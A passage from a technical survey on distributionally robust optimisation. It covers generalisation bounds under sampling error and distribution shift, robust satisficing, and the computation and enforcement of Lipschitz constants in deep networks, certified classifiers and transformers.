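| Wp with 1 < p < ∞ | r·(E‖∇ℓ‖∗^q)^(1/q) | first-order |
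| W2, squared error of a linear regression | 2r‖w‖∗√MSE + r²‖w‖∗² | exact |
| Wp for any p, absolute error of a linear regression | r‖w‖∗ | exact |
| W∞ (adversarial training) | r·E‖∇ℓ‖∗ | first-order |
| W∞ (adversarial training) | r·L | upper bound |
| KL, radius ρ | √(2ρ·Var(ℓ)) | first-order; exact for Gaussian P and linear loss |
| KL, P with transport constant C | L·√(2Cρ) | upper bound; exact for Gaussian P and linear loss |
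| Total variation, reweighting a sample | r·(highest loss − lowest loss) | upper bound; exact while r is at most the share of examples with the lowest loss |
| Kernel distance | r·‖ℓ‖ in the kernel's norm | upper bound |
| KL reweighting plus norm transport, convex loss on R^d | lowest value over λ ≥ L of λr + λ·log E[e^(ℓ/λ)], minus R(P) | exact |

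## Theorems about sampling error and about loss under a real shift

DRO can allow for both the difference between the training sample and its source distribution and the difference between the source and the target. Papers on DRO use "generalisation" for performance under either error, although the two call for different radii. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, so the radius can shrink with it. More source data doesn't reduce the shift to the target, so a radius that allows for that shift has to stay fixed. For example, collecting more images from an old camera doesn't bring their distribution closer to that of a new camera's images. Li and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees require a shrinking radius, which makes DRO more a remedy for overfitting than a method for handling sizeable shifts.

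### A ball that contains the source

The most direct way to allow for sampling error is to make the ball around the sample large enough to contain the source distribution P. The worst-case risk then bounds the true risk of every model from above at once. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credits the first such guarantee to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. For n examples of dimension d, their guarantee uses a radius of order n^(−1/max(2, d)).

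The dimension appears in the exponent because the volume of a ball of radius ε is proportional to ε^d. Suppose the source is uniform on the cube [0, 1]^d, and each of the n sample points is the centre of a Euclidean ball of radius ε. The total volume these balls cover is at most n·v·ε^d, where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If we choose ε so that this bound equals ½, at least half of the source's mass lies further than ε from every sample point. Any coupling has to move that mass at least ε, so the W1 distance between sample and source is at least ε/2. This ε is proportional to n^(−1/d).

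For 50,000 small colour images with 3,072 values each, n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and n^(−1/2) is 0.0045, both without their constant factors. Halving the radius at the slower rate would take 2^3072 times as many images. For the uniform distribution, including the constant gives ε ≈ 13.4, so the radius must be at least 6.7. Raising every pixel value by 0.1 moves an image by 0.1 · √3072 ≈ 5.5. A radius that allows only for sampling error would therefore be larger than the one needed for a visible change in brightness.

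Real images are far from uniformly distributed. If they lay close to a surface of dimension 20, the same volume argument would give a factor of 50,000^(−1/20) ≈ 0.58, which is still more than a hundred times n^(−1/2).

### Controlling losses instead of distances

By Kantorovich and Rubinstein's theorem, if the 1-Wasserstein ball of radius r around the sample Pₙ contains the source P, then the sampling error is at most r for the mean of every function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. This is a stronger guarantee than training needs, because these functions include very irregular ones that are not the loss of any candidate model. For a convex loss with Lipschitz constant L on R^d, the worst-case risk over the ball is R(Pₙ) + rL, so it bounds the true risk R(P) whenever R(P) − R(Pₙ) ≤ rL.

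Suppose that Lipschitz functions have light tails under P, with the constant C from the discussion of transport inequalities in the previous section. For a single model chosen before seeing the data, the usual exponential bound for an average of n independent examples gives

Prob( R(P) − R(Pₙ) ≥ rL ) ≤ exp( −n r² / (2C) ).

L cancels because a steeper loss can have larger sampling errors but also has a larger penalty. A radius of r = √(2C·log(1/δ)/n) makes the probability at most δ. With C = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, this radius is 0.0022. The dimension of the data affects the radius only through C, and for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every direction, C does not depend on the dimension.

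If there are N candidate models, log(1/δ) becomes log(N/δ), and a radius of 0.0052 is enough for a million models. With infinitely many models, the radius depends on how many clearly different losses they produce. If the candidates included every Lipschitz function, the ball would again have to contain the source, and the rate would return to n^(−1/d).

Gao proves a general version for Wp balls with p between 1 and 2. With a radius of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case risk plus a remainder of order 1/n bounds the true risk of all models simultaneously. The proof assumes that the source satisfies a transport inequality and that the set of losses has limited complexity. For W1, the proof relies on the equality between worst-case and Lipschitz-penalised risk. Gao also states the growth condition that Huang and colleagues later studied in detail.

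Earlier papers proved the n^(−1/2) rate in narrower settings. Gao reports that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019) proved it for W1 balls and models with a linear structure, such as linear regression, linear classification and their kernel versions. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy instead require the ball to contain at least one distribution, not necessarily the source, under which the truly best model is optimal.

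Estimating a mean shows how much smaller such a ball can be. If the loss is the squared distance from an image to a template, the best template under any distribution is that distribution's mean. For the uniform images above, the sample mean is typically about √(3072/(12 · 50,000)) ≈ 0.072 from the true mean. Shifting every sample image by the difference between the two means gives a distribution with the correct mean, so a radius of 0.072 is enough, whereas a ball that contains the source needs a radius of at least 6.7. Choosing the radius this way yields a confidence region for the best model. Gao objects that the general result holds only in the limit of a growing sample with the dimension fixed, which describes image data poorly.

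### Guarantees without a remainder

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes Gao's remainder for W2 balls. The proof starts from the dual problem, where λ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. If the best λ stays above some positive number, sampling error in the dual objective has the same effect as a small reduction in the radius. The worst-case risk around the sample at radius r is therefore at least the worst-case risk around the source at radius √(r(r − rₙ)), where rₙ is of order n^(−1/2). With r = 0.1 and rₙ = 0.01, the reduced radius is about 0.095.

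This theorem covers sampling error alone when r is just above rₙ. When r is fixed, it also covers every target within the reduced radius of the source, and that radius gets closer to r as the sample grows.

The radius also has an upper limit, about half of what Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius. The critical radius is the smallest at which the adversary can move all of the source's mass to points where some candidate model has its highest loss. Beyond it, that model's worst-case risk equals its maximum loss and no longer depends on the data. In the earlier logistic example with features between 0 and 1, the critical radius is 0.447, the distance from the data point to the corner where the loss is highest.

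The theorem assumes that the data lie in a bounded convex set, that the losses are twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives, and that no candidate loss is flat across the whole source. It also needs a condition on how losses decrease away from their maxima, unless the radius is small enough. ReLU networks fail the smoothness requirement. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the result to any continuous loss on a bounded set, including those of ReLU networks, and to many other transport costs.

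Their rate is for a radius measured by the average transport cost, which is the p-th power of the Wp distance. A cost of order n^(−1/2) is therefore a W1 distance of order n^(−1/2) but a W2 distance of order n^(−1/4). For 50,000 examples, n^(−1/2) is about 0.0045 and n^(−1/4) is about 0.067.

The constants are a bigger obstacle for deep networks. Le and Malick's guarantee applies only above a minimum sample size. If the maximum loss, the complexity of the model class, the lower limit on λ and the critical radius are all set to 1, their formula requires about 2.6 million examples at 95% confidence. The complexity term also grows with the square root of the number of weights. The lower limit on λ can be far below 1. For logistic regression with weights (3, 4) and data in a ball of diameter 1, they prove a value of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

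Their assumptions also exclude a model whose loss is the same everywhere. An example is a binary classifier with all weights at zero, which always predicts a probability of one half and has a critical radius of 0. The 2019 theorem on linear models also excludes this classifier, by keeping the weights away from zero. So the theorems permit a rate of n^(−1/2) for ReLU networks, but they do not give a usable radius for training a large network.

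Standard learning theory also bounds the true risk of an ERM solution by its training loss plus a term of order n^(−1/2). DRO includes such a term in the training objective and makes it larger for steeper losses. Neither guarantee covers a target distribution outside the ball.

### Three bounds on target loss

For a real shift, Birrell and Shen and others fix the radius of the ball around the source and study the worst-case risk over the targets in it. Li and colleagues study the excess loss on the actual target T, which is the trained model's expected loss on T minus J_T, the lowest loss that any candidate model achieves there. J_S is the lowest loss on the source S, and D = W1(S, T) is the size of the shift. Li and colleagues assume that the data are bounded and that each loss function takes values between 0 and M and has Lipschitz constant at most L.

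With high probability, the ERM solution satisfies

excess loss ≤ L·D + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error.

The first term comes from the inequality in the first section. The sampling error is of order n^(−1/2) and has two parts, one that depends on the complexity of the model class and one that depends on the confidence level. With M = 4.6, n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, the confidence part is 0.056.

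For DRO with radius r, the bound is

excess loss ≤ L·max(0, D − r) + Λ_r + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error.

Li and colleagues write the first term as L times the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball. When the target lies outside the ball, that distance is D − r. The mixture with weight r/D on the target and the rest on the source is r from the source and D − r from the target, and by the triangle inequality no distribution in the ball is closer to the target.

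DRO thus shrinks the shift term, and removes it once the ball contains the target, but adds Λ_r, the amount by which an adversary within the ball can raise the loss of the best source model. Neither change affects J_S − J_T, which Li and colleagues call the environment gap. The gap is positive and loosens the bound if the target is an easier task than the source, and is negative if the target is harder. Adding J_T to both sides gives a bound on total target loss, with J_S in place of the gap.

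Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the radius with an acceptable level of loss τ. It chooses the model with the smallest number k such that

R(Q) ≤ τ + k·W1(Q, Pₙ) for every distribution Q.

The number k is called the fragility. Li and colleagues set τ to the lowest training loss plus a tolerance ε, and prove

excess loss ≤ k·D + ε + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error.

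The fragility is at most L, so robust satisficing reduces the slope of the shift term, whereas DRO reduces the distance. Robust satisficing also adds ε to the bound. The sampling error now includes a term equal to 48·L times the diameter of the data space, divided by √n. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, this term is 11.9·L, which exceeds a maximum loss of 4.6 unless L is below about 0.39.

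For convex losses on R^d, robust satisficing is another form of Lipschitz regularisation. The worst-case risk at distance r is R(Pₙ) + r·Lip(ℓ), and robust satisficing requires this to be at most τ + kr for every r. At r = 0 the training loss must be at most τ, and for large r, k must be at least Lip(ℓ). Robust satisficing therefore minimises the Lipschitz constant subject to a limit on training loss, while DRO minimises the training loss plus a multiple of the Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues showing that, for convex problems, the two methods return the same solution for suitable choices of r and τ.

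### A lower bound for DRO need not mean a better model

Since Λ_r is at most rL, the shift and penalty terms for DRO add up to at most L·D whenever r ≤ D. DRO's bound improves on the ERM bound by rL − Λ_r. If the best source model has Lipschitz constant L, this improvement equals the gap between that model's penalised and worst-case risks. For losses that meet the growth condition, the gap is zero and DRO's bound is no better than ERM's. The bound improves only where the equality between DRO and Lipschitz regularisation does not hold, or where the best source model is smoother than the steepest candidate.

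Even then, DRO may not have found a better model. With all the source data at 0 and r = 0.11, the penalised risk of the two-unit network from the section on failures of equality exceeded its worst-case risk by 1.0. If that network is the only candidate, ERM and DRO both return it, but DRO's bound for a shift of size 0.11 is 1.0 lower than ERM's. The difference comes entirely from the analysis.

More generally, the DRO bound also holds for ERM when source data is unlimited. ERM then finds the best source model. Let P* be the distribution in the ball that is nearest to the target T. The model's target loss is at most its loss on P* plus L·W1(P*, T), and its loss on P* is at most J_S + Λ_r. Subtracting J_T gives the bound. With finite data, the adversary may be able to raise the ERM and DRO solutions' losses by different amounts, so the argument doesn't carry over exactly. DRO does guarantee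 the lowest worst-case risk over its ball, but a particular target may be far from the worst case.

### A model with one parameter

Li and colleagues illustrate their bounds with the loss |1 − xz|, where the model is a number x between 0 and 1 and each data point is a number z. The source distribution puts all its mass at z = 1, so there is no sampling error. ERM chooses x = 1, which has zero loss on the source distribution.

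As a function of z, the loss has slope at most x. It is convex, and the range of z is wide enough that its limits don't matter, so the worst-case risk is

1 − x + r·x = 1 − (1 − r)x.

This objective is smallest at x = 1 for every r < 1. The Lipschitz penalty raises the objective but leaves the ERM solution unchanged, because reducing x by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.1r but raises the source loss by 0.1. At r = 1 all values of x tie, and for r > 1 the solution jumps to x = 0, which does not depend on the data and has a loss of 1 everywhere.

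Robust satisficing with tolerance ε < 1 chooses x = 1 − ε, the flattest model with a source loss of at most ε. Suppose all the target mass is at z = a, so the size of the shift is |a − 1|. The table gives total target losses for r = 0.5 and ε = 0.6, with J_T added to the bounds.

| Target a | Lowest possible loss | Loss of ERM and DRO | Loss of robust satisficing | ERM bound | DRO bound | Robust satisficing bound |
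|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

The ERM bound is exact for every target, so no general bound can improve on the linear dependence noted in the first section. The DRO bound is the larger of |a − 1| and r, so it is never below the ERM bound. Robust satisficing does better for the two large shifts and worse for the two small ones. Its result at a = 3 is partly luck, because x = 0.4 is close to 1/3, the best value for that target.

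DRO with r = 2 would choose x = 0, and its loss would be 1 for all four targets. That is lower than ERM's loss when the target is 2 units away, but five times ERM's loss at a = 1.2. The example is extreme because the solution changes all at once, but it shows that a radius can be too small to have any effect and that a larger one can raise the loss substantially when the actual shift is small.

### Smooth predictors and concept shift

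The bounds so far treat an image and its label as one data point. Chen and Xia's bound from the first section has separate terms for covariate shift and concept shift, and smoothing the network lowers only the covariate shift term. If the clinic keeps its camera but adopts a new diagnostic rule, the distribution of images stays the same, and a smoother network has the same bound as a steeper one with the same source error.

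The multiplier on the concept term depends on how confident the predictions are. Changing a binary label changes the cross-entropy by |log(p/(1 − p))|, where p is the predicted probability, regardless of the network's slope at that image. If a new rule reverses 5% of the labels, the loss of a classifier that gives every old label a probability of 0.99 rises from 0.01 to 0.24. If the classifier gives every old label 0.9 instead, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.22. The less confident classifier has a slightly lower target loss, but both get the same 5% of images wrong, and those images cannot be identified in advance from source data.

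The concept term can be positive even if the labelling rule never changes. Suppose the true rule is y = 10x, all source inputs are at 0, all target inputs are at 0.1, and the loss is absolute error. A predictor that always answers 0 has Lipschitz constant 0 and no source error, but its target error is 1. Chen and Xia's pairing matches the source label 0 with the target label 1, so the concept term is 1. The bound by Guerra and colleagues, which adds the true map's Lipschitz constant to the model's, gives the same figure, (0 + 10) × 0.1 = 1. In both bounds, the change in the correct answer between source and target remains after smoothing the model.

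If the transport cost of changing a label is finite, the ball includes some concept shifts. The penalty then has to allow for wrong labels on the most confident predictions, as in the logistic example with κ = 0.2.

### Choosing the radius

Gao notes that people often choose the radius by cross-validation. They train with several radii and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples. If those examples come from the source, they contain sampling error but no shift. Cross-validation then selects a radius for the source, where the benefit of a positive radius shrinks as the sample grows. Azizian and colleagues and Le and Malick both leave an efficient selection procedure to future work.

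More source data cannot solve the problem. In a binary task, two possible targets could have the same images as the source, one with the same labels and the other with every label reversed. Any classifier with error e on one target has error 1 − e on the other, so its error is at least one half on one of them. The training data are identical in both cases, and no choice of radius, penalty or training method can avoid this. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Sutter and colleagues for the general result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is impossible without information beyond the training sample.

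The difficulty remains even without concept shift. In the |1 − xz| example, suppose the target may be at a = 1 or a = 3. The model x = 1 has zero loss at a = 1, and x = 1/3 has zero loss at a = 3. The best compromise is x = 0.5, which has a loss of 0.5 at both, and any other choice has a higher loss on at least one of them.

A modeller therefore has to add information about the shift, and which kind is available affects the choice of method. Li and colleagues first suppose that the shift's size D is known but its direction is not. DRO can then use r = D, which removes the shift term from its bound. For robust satisficing, they set τ to the ERM solution's worst-case loss over the ball of radius D. The two methods' penalties then agree up to sampling error, but the bound for robust satisficing still includes the term k·D, so the comparison favours DRO.

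They then suppose that the direction of the shift is known, for example that demand for a product will rise, but that its size is a guess. DRO sets r to the guessed distance, and robust satisficing sets τ to the ERM solution's loss at the guessed target. If the guess is at most a fraction 1 − k/L of the true distance (60% when k = 0.4L), robust satisficing has the smaller shift term. The robust satisficing penalty is also no larger than DRO's, up to sampling error, because DRO guards against every direction in the ball. If the guess is accurate or too large, DRO has no shift term but still has the larger penalty, so neither method has the smaller bound in general.

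Li and colleagues also compared actual costs in a simulated inventory network with rising demand. When initial orders were cheap and the guess was far too low, robust satisficing cost less than DRO. This advantage narrowed as initial orders became more expensive, and it eventually reversed when the guess was too high.

With unlabelled images from the target, one could estimate the covariate shift directly. But the distance between two samples is a poor estimate of the distance between their distributions, for the same reason that the radius shrinks as n^(−1/d). Two independent points from a standard normal distribution in 70 dimensions are typically √140 ≈ 11.8 apart, so two samples from that distribution look far apart even though the true distance is zero. Chen and Xia found that much larger samples helped only a little.

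Their correction splits each sample in half. It averages the squared distances between source halves and target halves, subtracts the average squared distance between halves of the same sample, and takes the square root. In their simulations with shifted normal distributions, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance. The theorem assumes Euclidean distance and light tails, and applies only above an unspecified sample size.

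Such an estimate can supply a radius for covariate shift. Estimating the concept shift also requires target labels, and a modeller who has those can measure the target loss directly. If no target images exist yet, the modeller can measure the distances between the clinic's past cameras and take the largest as r. The bound then depends on the assumption that the next camera differs from the old one by no more than past cameras differed from each other, and the modeller cannot confirm this from the old images.

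## Measured and enforced Lipschitz constants of deep networks

The bound R(P) + r·Lip(ℓ) depends on the average loss R(P), the radius r and the Lipschitz constant Lip(ℓ). We cannot determine the radius from the training data, but the constant is a property of the trained model, so in principle we can compute it. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a deep network, and the upper bounds that are easy to compute are often too large to be useful. Many researchers therefore design networks to have a small constant from the start, which somewhat reduces accuracy.

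### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear on each region of the input space where the same hidden units are active, and its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope in any of these regions. The two-unit network from the earlier sections, relu(10(x − 1)) − relu(10(x − 1) − 1), has four conceivable activity patterns. With both units off the slope is 0, with only the first on it is 10, and with both on it is 10 − 10 = 0. The pattern with only the second unit on would have slope −10, but it never occurs because the first unit switches on at a smaller x. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 10.

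With 100 hidden units there are up to 2^100 ≈ 10^30 patterns, and an exact method has to find the steepest one that actually occurs. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) cites Virmaux and Scaman (2018) for the result that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can compute it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

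Searching for steep places is much easier, but it gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) examines an ordinary 56-layer network at one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The network's margin, which is the lead of the highest class score over the next, falls from 10.2 to 0 within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146. The difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the vector of scores, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 146/√2 ≈ 103. The inequality requires an upper bound on the constant, so 103 cannot be used there, because the network may be steeper elsewhere.

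### The product of layer norms

A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches Euclidean distances by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. ReLU never increases distances. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

In the two-unit network, the first layer multiplies x by 10 for both hidden units, so its norm is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. The output weights are (1, −1), with norm √2 ≈ 1.41. The product of the norms is 20, twice the true constant, because it is calculated as if every layer received the change it stretches most. In this network, the first layer always moves both hidden units by the same amount, but the output is most sensitive when one rises and the other falls.

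This excess compounds with depth. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but each of its two layers has norm √2 and the product of the norms is 2. A stack of fifty copies still computes x, while the product grows to 2^50 ≈ 10^15. Even without such excess, fifty layers of norm 1.5 give a bound of about 640 million.

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, have the same problem. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the bound 1 + Lip(φ) for a block x + φ(x), so fifty blocks with Lip(φ) = 0.5 again give 640 million. For networks with arbitrary branches, the paper multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and adds up the results. It also splits a network at the points through which every path passes and multiplies the bounds of the pieces, which it describes as significantly tighter.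 But if the pieces' bounds come from the path formula, their product equals the same sum over paths, so the split saves computation without lowering the bound.

Software usually estimates layer norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector and measures the stretch. Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes it too small. If the estimates for fifty layers are each 5% too low, their product is too small by a factor of 13. Brau and colleagues also describe a case in which flawed certification software declared 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Gram iteration, an alternative, avoids underestimating the norm by bounding it from above.

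### Which inputs the constant must cover

A global Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of possible inputs, while a local one holds only for pairs within some region, such as a small ball around one image. A local constant is enough to certify a single prediction against small perturbations. It also covers a W∞ ball whose radius is no larger than the region's, since no example moves further than the W∞ radius.

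A W1 guarantee needs more, because the adversary may move a few examples a long way. The constant must bound the rise in loss from every source example to every input the target might contain. A global constant over the permitted range of pixel values does this, though it may overstate the worst case. When all the data lie at 0, the two-unit network has a local constant of 0 within a distance of 1, but a W1 adversary can raise its risk by moving mass to 1.1.

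If the loss is bounded, we can extend a local constant to a W1 ball. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M, and moving a source example by up to ε raises its loss by at most K per unit of distance. Moving it by d > ε raises the loss by at most M, which is less than (M/ε)·d. No move from a source example can therefore raise the loss by more than max(K, M/ε) per unit of distance, so this number can replace Lip(ℓ) in the bound. Very small certified neighbourhoods give weak W1 guarantees because M/ε is then large. For a loss capped at 4.6 and a radius of 0.1, the constant is at least 46, however flat the network is near the data.

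### Self-attention on unbounded inputs

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent a text as a sequence of vectors called tokens. Their self-attention layers replace each token with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between tokens. Because the input appears both in the weights and in the vectors being averaged, the layer's slope grows with the size of the input.

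Suppose there are two tokens, the single numbers t and s, and all the learned weights are 1. The layer's output for the first token is

t + (s − t)·σ(t(s − t)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. At t = 0, its slope with respect to t is 1/2 + s²/4. This is 25.5 for s = 10 and about 2,500 for s = 100, so no finite constant covers every s. Luo and colleagues credit the general result to a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues.

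On bounded inputs the constant is finite, but the collected bounds on it grow with input size and text length. Layer normalisation, another standard component, divides a token by the spread of its entries, and its slope grows without limit as that spread approaches zero.

Furuya and colleagues replace the usual layer with a single gradient step, which subtracts η times the gradient of a convex function from the input. If that gradient changes by at most S per unit of distance, the step multiplies small displacements along any principal direction of curvature by a factor between 1 − ηS and 1. This factor is never below −1 when η ≤ 2/S, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. S is finite on bounded inputs. They prove that networks of such layers can approximate any real-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in one token and Lipschitz in the surrounding context. The constant of 1 applies only while the context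 stays fixed, but a shift in a body of text would normally change the context too.

### Penalties and constraints

The simplest way to encourage a small Lipschitz constant is to train with a gradient penalty, which is the first-order penalty for a Wp ball with p > 1. This penalty depends only on the slopes at the training examples, so it does not guarantee a small constant.

Constraints on the weights guarantee an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose a weight matrix has singular values 2 and 0.5. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by its largest singular value, leaving 1 and 0.25. Spectral capping reduces only the values above 1, leaving 1 and 0.5, and orthogonalisation sets both to 1. Each resulting layer has Lipschitz constant 1, so a stack of them has constant at most 1, but the methods differ in how much they shrink inputs in the other directions.

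*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such methods on a three-layer network for CIFAR-10. Spectral normalisation and two versions of capping came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay, at a lower Lipschitz bound. Spectral normalisation and weight decay both reached a lower loss at a given bound with the Muon optimiser, which limits the spectral norm of weight updates, than with the more common AdamW.

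An orthogonal layer preserves every distance, so the product of norms does not overstate the effect of the linear layers. A ReLU between them still discards information, since it sends both −1 and −2 to 0. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use activations that sort their inputs or take absolute values, which keep slopes at size 1. According to Brau and colleagues, both networks with sorting activations and 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections can approximate any real-valued 1-Lipschitz function. The constraint therefore still allows any sufficiently smooth classifier, and the harder task is to find a good one by training.

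Several methods aim to keep a matrix W orthogonal during training. Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, penalise the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty alone changes a singular value σ to σ + σ(1 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. But training includes only a few such steps per update, and the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, so the layers are only roughly orthogonal.

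Parameterisation avoids this by learning an unrestricted matrix θ and using exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation. The network must recompute this matrix throughout training, which takes a lot of computation for large layers.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at every training step. Because the rotations are small, a few terms of the exponential series are usually enough to compute them. In two dimensions, stopping at the squared term for a rotation of 0.03 radians lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. This error would accumulate to 0.1% after 10,000 steps, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data).

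LipNeXt also drops convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges joined, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Its certificates assume exact arithmetic, but Brau and colleagues point out that the model is trained in low precision, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

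### Scale, margin and temperature

If a network's scores have Lipschitz constant L and an image has margin m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L), the image's certified radius, can change the predicted class. On the same CIFAR-10 image where the ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of 0.24. This margin is thirty times smaller than the ordinary network's, but the perturbation needed to change the predicted class is more than three times as long.

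Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies both m and L by 100, so the predictions and certified radii stay the same. Likewise, dividing any Lipschitz network's scores by its constant makes it 1-Lipschitz. The size of the constant is therefore not evidence about robustness unless the margins are also known.

Newhouse and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks that both reached about 45% accuracy but had Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. When they attacked both networks, the one with the smaller bound kept a higher accuracy as the perturbations grew. This result is better evidence of robustness than the difference in bounds, because dividing the second network's scores by 501 would give it the same bound as the first without changing which perturbations alter its predictions.

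The DRO penalty uses the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which depends on the temperature t as well as the network's Lipschitz constant L. Cross-entropy loss turns scores into probabilities, and many training methods first divide the scores by t. The loss then has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L/t with respect to the image. For example, a 1-Lipschitz network with ten classes might score the correct class 0.34 above the other nine, which are tied.

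| Temperature | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Bound on the loss's constant | Loss bound after a move of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 1.4 | 2.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 7.1 | 1.68 |
| 0.077 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18.4 | 1.94 |

The predicted class and the certified radius of 0.24 are the same in every row. When margins are this small, confident predictions require a low temperature, which raises the penalty. A Lipschitz penalty on the loss can therefore fall just because the model becomes less confident.

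Brau and colleagues report that training with a higher temperature improves certification at large radii but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Another common technique is to subtract √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss. The loss then counts an image as correctly classified only if the margin is large enough to certify a radius of ε.

### Certified image classifiers with billions of parameters

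Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Radii are measured with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, and a common choice is 36/255 ≈ 0.141. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Parameters | Radius used for training and testing | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified accuracy |
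|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.141 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The radius limit during training was 1.5 times the test radius. The 57.0% and the 22.4% come from different models. Training for the larger radius lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

The paper claims gains in certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks of 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 0.141. At radius 1, the only earlier network in the comparison has 51 million parameters and reached 14.2%. At radius 0.141, an earlier network with 86 million parameters reached 40.7% using artificially generated training images, 0.5 points below the largest LipNeXt, which did not use them. Architecture, size and data all differ between these models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect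 of size.

The paper's scaling experiments isolate the effect of network size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide, with about sixteen times the parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width had almost no effect. Further growth would probably help, but slowly at this rate.

Accuracies are higher on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, classifies 92.7% of the unperturbed test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at radius 0.141, 68.6% at 0.282 and 55.8% at 0.424. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the target accuracy.

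The same approach works for models that label every pixel of a street scene. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker uses a perturbation of limited size to change the least certain pixels first. If every pixel has a certified radius of 0.01, a Euclidean perturbation of size 0.1 can change the labels of at most (0.1/0.01)² = 100 pixels, because the sum of the squared changes is limited. They note that this bound is pessimistic because it allows any change in the scores of the permitted size, including changes that no real input could produce.

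### Transformers with enforced bounds

Enforcing a Lipschitz bound has so far reduced performance much more in language models. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. They removed layer normalisation, rescaled attention and limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training.

| Limit on the weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
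|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none (standard model) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The model that matched the standard model needed four times the training data and an extremely large Lipschitz bound. A much smaller transformer did better on Shakespeare's text, reaching 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

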